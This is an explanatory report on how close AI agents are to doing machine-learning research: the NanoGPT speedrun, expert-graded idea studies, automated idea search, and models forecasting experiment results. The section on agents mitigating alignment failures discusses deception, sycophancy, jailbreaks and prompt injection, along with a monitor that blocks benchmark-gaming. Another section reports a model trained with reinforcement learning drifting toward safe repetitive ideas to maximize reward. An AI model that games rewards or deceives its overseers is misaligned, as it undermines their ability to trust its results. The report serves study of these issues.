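# Automating Algorithmic Research with AI: How Close Models Are to Human Machine-Learning Researchers, and What Follows If They Match Them

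## What automated algorithmic research is and how it could feed on itself

In machine learning, algorithmic research is the search for methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. In automated algorithmic research, AI systems do this work. They are usually language models running as agents, which means they work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor and a GPU, the kind of chip on which most models train. The prospect draws attention because, if models can do this research as well as people, they could find methods that produce better models, and those models could find still better methods.

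### Better methods and more chips

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. Training feeds it text, measures its error in predicting each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the numbers to make its predictions slightly better. An algorithmic improvement is a change in method that achieves the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same amount.

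One example is the optimizer, the rule that decides how far to move each of a model's numbers after each batch of text. For a long time, most language models were trained with an optimizer named Adam. In October 2024, Keller Jordan and his collaborators released another, Muon. It treats the proposed change to a layer of the network as a matrix G, which factors into G = USVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and S holds the size of the change along each. Muon drops S and applies UVᵀ, so that every direction gets a step of similar size. Computing the factors exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. Jordan (2024) reported in *Modded-NanoGPT* that a small model needed about two thirds as much text with Muon, a sample efficiency about 1.5 times better, for less than 2% extra running time.

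Researchers can also change the data mix, which means choosing how much code, mathematics and ordinary web text goes into training and which documents to throw out. Companies now have language models do much of this filtering, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Researchers can also improve post-training, which uses example dialogues, human ratings and practice problems to turn a predictor of text into something useful. OpenAI made ChatGPT from an existing model, GPT-3.5, in this way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis in which a single post-training innovation often improved performance in a particular domain as much as using more than five times the training compute would have,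 and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times the compute.

The other way to get a better model is to add chips. GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 with far more computing behind it. A method that halves the computing needed for a result is worth as much as twice the chips, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. More chips require factories, electricity and money, but a new method, once found, works on every chip already installed. Anthropic calls gains from better methods "compute multipliers" and, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in November, says that they "stack."

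It is hard to measure how fast methods improve. Forethought relies mainly on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate leaves out post-training. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quoted in January, OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and he could now beat that model's score for about $73. This 600-fold fall reflects both better methods and better, cheaper chips, so measuring the effect of methods alone requires holding the chips constant.

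### The NanoGPT speedrun

Jordan runs the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model began as a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The clock stops when the model reaches a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

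Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical p of e^(−3.28), or about 3.8%, as if the model were choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of text. Results vary randomly between runs, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 0.01 significance level, that the mean loss meets the target.

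Karpathy's version took 45 minutes in May 2024. Within nine days, Jordan cut that to 31.4 minutes by tuning the learning rate and changing how the network encodes word positions. Muon brought the time down to 24.9 minutes that October, and ten days later further refinements and architectural changes brought it to 15.2. In November, a more selective form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw information from earlier tokens, cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 records by May 2025, with the time down to just under 3 minutes.

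After a lull, the record began to fall again, reaching 2 minutes 20 seconds in the autumn of 2025 (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*) and 81.2 seconds in May 2026. In October 2026, Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut it from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the network hints drawn from n-grams, short runs of tokens whose likely continuation a program can look up. This single sixfold speedup was larger than the combined speedup from all the earlier records since the start of 2025, which was a little over fivefold.

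### One turn of the research cycle

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A practical example is the modded nanoGPT record of May 2026, which three Yale students set by taking 0.6 seconds off the previous time (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*).

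They had to propose ideas, which they drew from recent papers, the leaderboard of another contest, and long sessions with two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The winning idea was a correction to attention. When attention collects information for a token from the text so far, part of what it collects is a copy of the token's own content, which the network already holds elsewhere. The correction subtracts that copy.

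They also had to choose among a couple of dozen candidate ideas. Researchers call the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing, before running an experiment, research taste. The students needed less of it than most researchers because each trial took so few resources. They tried each idea once and immediately dropped about a third.

Writing the code came next. The final change was only about 15 lines long, but the first versions of several other branches had bugs. The students could not tell whether a difference in loss came from the idea or from the bug, so they required every architectural change to start out numerically identical to the existing record.

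Then they ran the experiment properly, usually eight times, because the loss varied by about 0.0014 by chance, which would have hidden any smaller effect. Eight 80-second runs take about 11 minutes. Excluding set-up, that costs about $4 at the rental price implied by Karpathy's figure, about $24 an hour for eight H100s.

Last, they interpreted the results. The first version of the correction just missed the target, with a mean loss of 3.2816. The students suspected that full strength was too much for some parts of the network, so they let the network learn a separate strength for each of its attention heads (the parallel units that look back at earlier text). The learned strengths ranged from 0.08 to 0.96, which suggested that the correction was useful but that using one fixed strength had been a mistake. When they extended the correction to more layers, the loss fell enough for them to stop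 training 30 steps sooner.

In this cycle, the run uses the GPUs, and the other steps mostly take thought. Toner and colleagues make a related distinction between research scientists at AI companies, who form hypotheses and interpret surprises, and research engineers, who write the code and keep experiments from crashing. A researcher who picks better ideas needs fewer runs, and so less computing, but cannot do without runs altogether. One of the students' failed ideas was to train on shorter passages first, which on paper should have saved about 3 seconds. They found by trying it that each change of length made the software recompile, which took more time than the shorter passages saved.

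Once a model does the thinking, that thinking uses compute too. An AI company then has three uses for its chips: training compute for the released or flagship models, experiment compute for testing research ideas, and inference compute for running finished models, including any that work as researchers. All three can draw on the same chips, so a GPU that is running an automated researcher is not available for that researcher's experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's own use of AI in research, reports that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time but still use compute.

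### How much a small contest can stand in for frontier work

Zhao and colleagues chose the speedrun as a test for AI agents because its records combine new algorithms with close attention to hardware, as the development of large models does. Some of its discoveries have been used elsewhere. *Aster* (2026) notes that Muon was later used to train Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, and Karpathy credits the speedrun with many of the improvements behind his $73 figure. Jordan responded to the complaint that such tricks would not scale by enlarging the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's replication.

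That is decent evidence for models of 1.5 billion parameters, but frontier models are far larger. Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's methods probably will not scale. Brunborg's hints may be among them, since a big model that trains for months has time to learn the common n-grams by itself. A short run can also make a good method look useless. The students tried several optimizers that keep slow running averages and found that they didn't help, because the averages need more than 1,500 steps to warm up and the whole run was shorter. The same optimizers might do well in a long training run.

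The speedrun differs from research at a company in more than scale. Its rules fix the text, so nobody can win with a better data mix, and in January 2025 they excluded a run that would have taken the record with a better tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The contest also leaves out post-training. Most importantly, contestants start with a goal and a numerical measure of whether they have reached it. In a company, someone has to decide which problem should get the chips, and whether a gain on a small model is promising enough to risk a large training run on. Anthropic identifies this kind of judgement as the part of research where people still have the advantage. Success at the speedrun, by a person or a machine, is therefore good evidence of skill at improving a training recipe but weak evidence of skill at deciding what to improve.

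### Four ideas that travel under one name

People often run together four things that can happen separately, and the speedrun helps to pull them apart.

The Yale students used language models to look for ideas but made the decisions themselves. The benefit of this kind of help is usually called uplift, which means how much faster or better people work with an AI system than without it.

AI can also do research alone. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports runs in which agents worked by themselves on a version of the contest limited to optimizers, and the best run closed 82% of the gap to the human record. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own questions, which goes well beyond carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction.

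Recursive self-improvement also requires AI systems to improve the process that makes their successors, and those successors to be better at improving it again. An agent that trains a 124-million-parameter model faster has not done this, because that model will never do research. The agent's discovery would have to be used to train the next agent. Something close to this has already happened, but with people making the discovery. Muon came out of the speedrun and was used to train Kimi K2, and Kimi K3, a later model in the same line, was among the agents that Prime Intellect used to work on optimizers.

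Software-only acceleration means AI progress that keeps getting faster through better algorithms alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement would not necessarily produce it, because each generation of models could be better at research than the last and still make slower progress. This would happen if the difficulty of finding further improvements grew faster than the models' research ability. A speed-up in AI progress would not prove that software-only acceleration was happening either, since companies might have bought more chips.

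### From Good to the AI companies

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The writer Vernor Vinge later quoted this passage in an essay on the singularity.

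Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but one that can do AI research would be enough to begin the process. His conclusion also depends on assumptions about how much better each new machine would be, how soon it would arrive, and whether the improvements would grow or shrink. These don't follow from a machine's ability to design a better one. Good also treated design as purely intellectual, though much of it is trial and error, as the students' dead branches show on a small scale.

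Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later popularised the term recursive self-improvement, according to Salvaggio's sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In 2026 AI companies began using the term to describe their own plans, but they define it differently. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which the company says has not happened yet. OpenAI uses it more loosely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, to mean AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. OpenAI adds that it does not know how to achieve the full form safely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work and reserves "recursive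 self-improvement" for the point at which the process needs no human intervention. Recursive self-improvement is therefore already under way by OpenAI's definition, but not by Anthropic's or the Institute's.

Experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about what is happening as well as what to call it. Some saw today's practice as the early stages of Good's loop, while others saw it as another software tool, a change comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Who is right depends on whether models can generate and judge research ideas as well as people do, when they might if they cannot yet, and what would limit progress once they can. That limit could be ideas that get harder to find, too few chips for the experiments, or the months it takes to train each new model.

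## Machine-written research ideas, judged by experts and then tried

The simplest way to compare people's research ideas with a model's is to have experts grade both without knowing which is which. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large-scale study to do this. It recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed, with 24 doing both. The writers, mostly PhD students, had ten days and earned $300, and the five with the best-rated ideas won another $1,000. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy, coding or work in many languages, and proposed a new prompting method, a way of wording the input to an already trained model so that it answers better. Prompting needs no training runs, which made it practical for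 other people to try the ideas later.

The machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from mid-2024. For each topic, it collected up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, each time given ten of the most relevant papers. A program deleted near-duplicates, which left only about 200 ideas. The model then compared these in pairs over five rounds, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and the proposals with the most wins went to the reviewers. The researchers did not fully trust this ranking, so Si also picked 49 machine ideas by hand, only 17 of which matched the model's choices.

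The study took several precautions to keep reviewers from preferring one group for reasons unrelated to the ideas. Every human idea had a machine counterpart on the same topic. People and the model filled in the same template, which asked for a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback. Another model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts tried to tell the rewritten human proposals from the machine ones and were right half the time, no better than guessing.

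On a ten-point scale, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the machine ideas 5.64 and the hand-picked machine ideas 5.81. The difference was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Reviewers also found the machine ideas more exciting (5.19 against 4.55). They rated the human ideas slightly more feasible (6.61 against 6.34), but that difference could easily be chance. Overall scores were close for the human and machine ideas, at 4.68 and 4.85, while the hand-picked set scored 5.34.

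The study compared a model's favourites out of thousands of ideas with fairly ordinary human ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought up their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure gives 72% for full papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers mostly gave high scores to proposals that sounded new and interesting. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings for excitement (0.85) and hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10).

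### What happened when people carried the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, took ideas from the first study and had 43 researchers turn them into finished projects. Each participant named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told its source. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got a machine one. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset or the comparison methods, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers graded the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

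| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | Machine ideas: proposal | Machine ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine ideas lost between one and two points on every measure. The human ideas' scores dropped only on the overall grade, by 0.6. The difference between the two groups' declines is statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. The study does establish that the machine ideas' earlier advantage disappeared. Participants spent 94 hours on a machine idea and 113 on a human one, which may explain some of the machine ideas' decline, although reviewers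 rated code quality the same in both groups.

The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. Reviewers could tell from a proposal what the method was, how it differed from earlier work and why it might succeed, but not whether it did succeed, and many assumed that it would. One wrote that a machine idea for reducing bias would be "a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference" if the experiments worked, but admitted that they might not. Reviewers also couldn't tell from a proposal how the method compared with something simpler or how much computing it needed. One machine idea, Empathetic Cascading Networks, did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, and another needed a great deal of computing.

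A proposal can also score well by promising work that is never done. Reviewers liked a machine idea called Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting partly because it planned to have native speakers judge the results. To save time and money, the person who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, which a later reviewer counted as a weakness. The same substitution was made for six of the 24 machine ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving those six out did not change the result, so over-ambitious plans explain little of the drop in scores. Proposal scores generally predicted the scores of finished projects poorly. Among the machine ideas, more exciting proposals tended to lead to less exciting projects.

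Model judges had the same trouble. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) gave agents seven problems from competitions at machine-learning conferences, such as forecasting rainfall from satellite data or making a network forget part of what it was trained on. OpenAI's o1 model then graded how innovative each agent's method was. The correlation between these grades and how much each method improved the competition score was −0.06, so the grades were almost no use for predicting which methods worked.

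Weak programming was probably part of the reason, because a good idea in broken code scores as badly as a poor idea. The best agent, which ran on an experimental Gemini model, closed only 9.3% of the gap between the starting method and the top human entry. It fixed only 17% of the errors that occurred when it ran its code. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from winning teams and published papers, its average fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, but at least one of several attempts was more likely to succeed. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and agents now write research code far more reliably.

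### Letting models test their own ideas

If experts learn so little from reading a proposal, someone has to run the experiment, which took a hundred hours of skilled work per idea in the 2025 study. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated that step in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A program called the Implementer gives a language model the existing training code and an idea written in ordinary language, and the model drafts ten versions of the code change. If a draft does not fit the existing code, the system returns the error message to the model, which can revise the draft up to twice. The first draft that fits goes to a Scheduler, which finds free GPUs, and then to a Worker, which runs the training and records the result. On one of the two test problems, around 90% of the ideas from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models produced a valid result.

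That problem was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The other was a post-training task that used reinforcement learning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The model attempts problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The starting method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

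To find good ideas, the researchers used an evolutionary search. In the first round the model writes a batch of new ideas, 50 for the mathematics task or 80 for the speedrun, and the system runs all of them. In the next round, half of the batch comes from showing the model the ideas that beat the starting method and asking it to combine their strengths. For the other half, the model sees a random selection of earlier ideas and has to come up with something completely different. As the rounds go on, the share of combinations grows. On the speedrun, with GPT-5 as the model, this worked clearly better than sampling the same number of ideas independently. After ten rounds the best results were these:

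| Task | Starting method | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: minutes to reach the speedrun's target loss | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human result on the mathematics task is the best entry from students in a Stanford graduate course, who were assigned the same problem. This is a reasonable baseline, but well short of the best that specialists could do. By the second round, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had found the winning recipe, which was to drop two parts of GRPO that guard against overly large updates and then tune the settings carefully.

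On the speedrun, however, the search made training only 1.8 times as fast, while human contestants had made it about 17 times as fast by December 2025. The contestants had been building on one another's records for a year and a half, while the search had ten rounds. The search also optimized for a slightly different target, the lowest loss after 25 minutes, because runs of equal length were easier to manage. But more rounds would probably not have brought two of the three models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, close to the human record, because their results stopped improving early. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

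About 91% of Opus's speedrun ideas went beyond adjusting settings and needed new code for a change that the original program did not support. Several of the models' ideas closely resembled papers published in the previous three months, though the models could not search the literature. For example, Opus proposed mixing each token's representation with those of the two or three tokens before it, much like a published technique called canon layers.

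Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to have better ideas. Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, wrote a large batch of ideas, the system ran them, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to propose the kinds that scored well. Over 40 rounds, the average score on the mathematics task rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best score in each round fluctuated without rising.

This happened because an idea whose code crashed scored zero, and training rewarded the average score. An idea that always runs and reaches 50% accuracy averages 0.50, while one that would reach 70% but crashes half the time averages 0.35, so training favours the first. On the speedrun, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch made one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalisation layer for another or averaging the network's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 of the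 128 did. The model's reasoning also got shorter, probably because long reasoning led to complicated ideas, which crashed more often.

A company that wants a better training method needs one idea that beats its current method, and a batch that repeats the same two safe suggestions is unlikely to contain one. The search partly avoided this problem because it kept its best results and reserved part of every batch for new ideas. The researchers tried a few remedies for the reward-based training, including a penalty for similar ideas, but saw no clear gains in the early rounds. A different reward or a stronger model than Qwen3-30B might do better.

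### Agents against 28 alignment researchers

By August 2026 agents were beating experienced researchers at one kind of post-training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Methods for reducing these behaviours don't save computing power, so they are not algorithmic progress in the strict sense. But developing them is very similar work, because it also involves choosing the data and the training objective, running the training and checking whether it helped.

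Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They began with a literature survey prepared by other agents. Each agent then proposed a method, wrote it up, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the score where the other four could see it. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. It combined several benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve the model on even one of them scored zero overall. A monitoring model rejected methods that trained on the benchmarks or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

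For the human baseline, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. At the paper's rate of $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost about $130 for that time, excluding GPUs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

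The setup favored the agents. The researchers submitted a written plan without seeing any results, while the agents could correct their mistakes after every run. The agents' score was also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, which inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

Anthropic's summary compares the 85% of the gap that the agents closed on deception with 20% for the human proposals, but the 20% is an average over six proposals. According to the same summary, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner print the two methods side by side in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer version of the paper. Both methods have the same central idea, which is to train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives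 when someone asks plainly. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. The agents' lead on deception seems to have come more from refinement than from a better starting idea.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether starting from a human idea helps. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that began without one, and they suggest that current agents may not need direction from experienced people. The agents may also have converged on similar methods wherever they started. When five agents started from five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. On sycophancy, 98% of all the methods used a single published technique. A particular researcher's suggestion was less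 useful to the agents because they were already working from mostly human-written literature.

Forcing the agents to be more original had mixed effects. In two extra runs, a judge model accepted only proposals it found surprising, which raised the winning methods' novelty scores well above those of the human ideas. The new methods matched or beat the old ones on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method for power-seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse. As in MLRC-Bench, novelty judgements did little to predict how well a method worked.

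### What small models and measurable targets leave out

The models in the main experiment had only two to seven billion parameters, but the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model, and closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Sonnet 5 could choose only the data, so the result does not show that agents can invent new training methods for a frontier model.

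The dependence on a score is the more serious limit. When the longer report's agents worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), they closed 71% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks that they had not seen, the same method widened the gap by 12% on one and closed 2% of it on the other. The main experiment avoided this because people had chosen several different benchmarks for each problem, and that choice accounts for a good deal of the agents' success. The scores can also miss damage. Instruction following got worse with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check on general ability missed this because it could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. A search made up of half-hour runs also cannot target a failure that nobody has measured yet, or one that appears only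 after an agent has worked for days.

### From single proposals to searches

In 2024 a model's ideas, written without feedback, looked better than they turned out to be. By 2026 agents could produce methods that beat what experienced researchers proposed on paper. Both the models and the procedure had changed, and none of these studies cleanly separates their effects.

Better models were certainly part of it, because the agents in MLRC-Bench could also run and revise their code, with eight attempts per problem, and still closed less than a tenth of the gap to the best human entries. But testing also mattered a great deal. If the 150 methods in the August experiment were spread evenly over 48 hours, the agents needed about 20 of them to overtake the best of roughly four human ideas per problem. Their first ideas were therefore usually no better than the best expert's, and they got ahead by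 trying many things quickly and building on what worked.

An earlier Anthropic experiment is consistent with this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic, nine agents working in parallel recovered 97% of the performance lost by not having correct answers to train on. This took 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. These agents also received a score after each attempt.

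There is now good evidence that models can generate useful research ideas for problems where a trial takes minutes and yields a trustworthy score. The evidence is much weaker on whether a model or a human researcher would have the better idea if each could try only one. This matters in frontier development, where researchers have to discard most ideas without testing them at full scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was poor at this kind of selection in 2024. When it compared proposals in pairs, it agreed with the reviewers only 53% of the time.

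## Whether models can predict which ideas will work

Models can now write research ideas for almost nothing, but testing them is still expensive because every trial uses GPUs, even when agents run it. A wrong choice in the speedrun wastes about ten minutes on one machine, but testing an idea properly at an AI company can require training a new model. If one idea in ten works, a company that picks at random needs ten runs on average to find a good one. A judge whose picks work twice as often cuts that to five, which helps as much as doubling the chips set aside for experiments.

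Models' own ideas fail often enough that it matters whether models can predict which ones will work. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked three models for changes that would improve a working program. The ideas from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 raised the score 88% of the time, those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62% and those from Kimi K3 52%.

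### Picking the better of two ideas

Early tests gave a model two ideas for the same goal and asked which had worked better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took its pairs from conference papers. A pair might be two jailbreaking methods. The winner was the one that did better on most of the source paper's benchmarks. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Another 6,000 pairs were used for training.

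Models often change their answer when the two ideas swap places, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model was right both times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even with a program that searched earlier papers for relevant results. The paper describes this as no better than guessing. Guessing once per pair and keeping that answer would score 50%, but guessing separately each time would score 25%, so the model may have had a little ability to predict the winner. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) with the 6,000 examples raised its score to 77%. The fine-tuned model was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. This suggests it hadn't just learned to pick the newer idea, which usually wins in the paper that introduces it.

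For a human baseline, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers on each of five topics. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best-scoring researcher on each topic raises the human figure to 27 (60.0%). The system's seven-pair lead over the vote is suggestive, but its two-pair lead over the best individuals means very little. The researchers also agreed little about what would work. Each sided with the group's majority 75% of the time on average, and random guessing would produce 69%.

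The system also reached 63.6% accuracy on 35 unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' study, in which people carried out ideas generated by humans and by machines. Reviewers' ratings of those proposals had predicted the results poorly.

A year later, a much smaller model did about as well after similar training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and it picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. An answer counted only if the model picked the winner with the pair shown in both orders, so GPT-5 was well above the 25% expected from coin flips.

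The small model's advantage did not extend to unfamiliar fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The main test used the same leaderboards as the training data, although no idea appeared in both, so the model may have learned what tends to win on those benchmarks. It also learned something more general, because the best variant scored 67.5% on the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected.

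Fine-tuning on past results therefore seems to teach a model a lot about one field and less about research in general. That could be enough for an AI company, which wants predictions about its own training methods and has private records of its experiments, including the failures that are rarely published. Bansal and colleagues cite a recent study in which records of past experiments improved models' predictions about changes to language-model training.

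### Predicting how much a change will help

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show whether it is worth a week of computing or hardly worth running. Bansal and colleagues asked for a numerical prediction instead. They took eight tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs or predicting taxi fares. On each task they started from a program that scored near the middle of the public leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to the program, then two further changes to each of the four new versions, and wrote the code for their own ideas. This gave 12 ideas per model on each task, or 288 in total, of which 269 had usable results.

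Five models then predicted the score after each edit. They received the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact edits to the code. Since a score change of 0.01 can be large on one task and small on another, the researchers divided every score change by σ, the standard deviation of all the score changes on that task.

| Model | R² | Right direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
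| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

In one competition, the goal was to predict whether an online request for a free pizza would succeed. Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column with the giver's username, if known. This nearly reveals the answer, since a request with a known giver presumably succeeded. The change improved the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 had predicted a slightly worse score.

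A model's predictions could be excellent on one task and poor on another. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a task with tables of numbers to 0.02 on identifying leaves. A company therefore couldn't assume that a model with a good record on one kind of problem would be reliable on another.

The slope compares the size of the predictions with the size of the real changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2σ, and every model underestimated large changes in this way. Any careful forecaster with incomplete information would do the same, because some of the causes of an exceptional result can't be known beforehand. Someone choosing ideas needs the reverse comparison, which is the average real gain when a model predicts a gain of 1σ. Dividing R² by the slope gives about 0.8σ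 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6σ for Kimi K3, so by this measure the predictions were a little too large.

Bansal and colleagues also checked for two problems that would matter if an agent had to judge its own proposals. The first was favouritism, which they did not find. A model's predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01σ more optimistic, relative to the other models' predictions, and that difference could easily be chance. The second was that results might depend on which model wrote the code. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, the scores differed by less than 0.25σ for 58 of them.

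The test was probably easier than real selection in one respect. The researchers told the models to make half of the ideas plausible but harmful, to get a spread of good and bad outcomes. A real list contains only ideas that somebody expects to help, and those are harder to tell apart. The tasks were also small, with runs of at most 15 minutes. No people made the same predictions, so the study can't show whether Opus 5.5 predicts better or worse than a good engineer.

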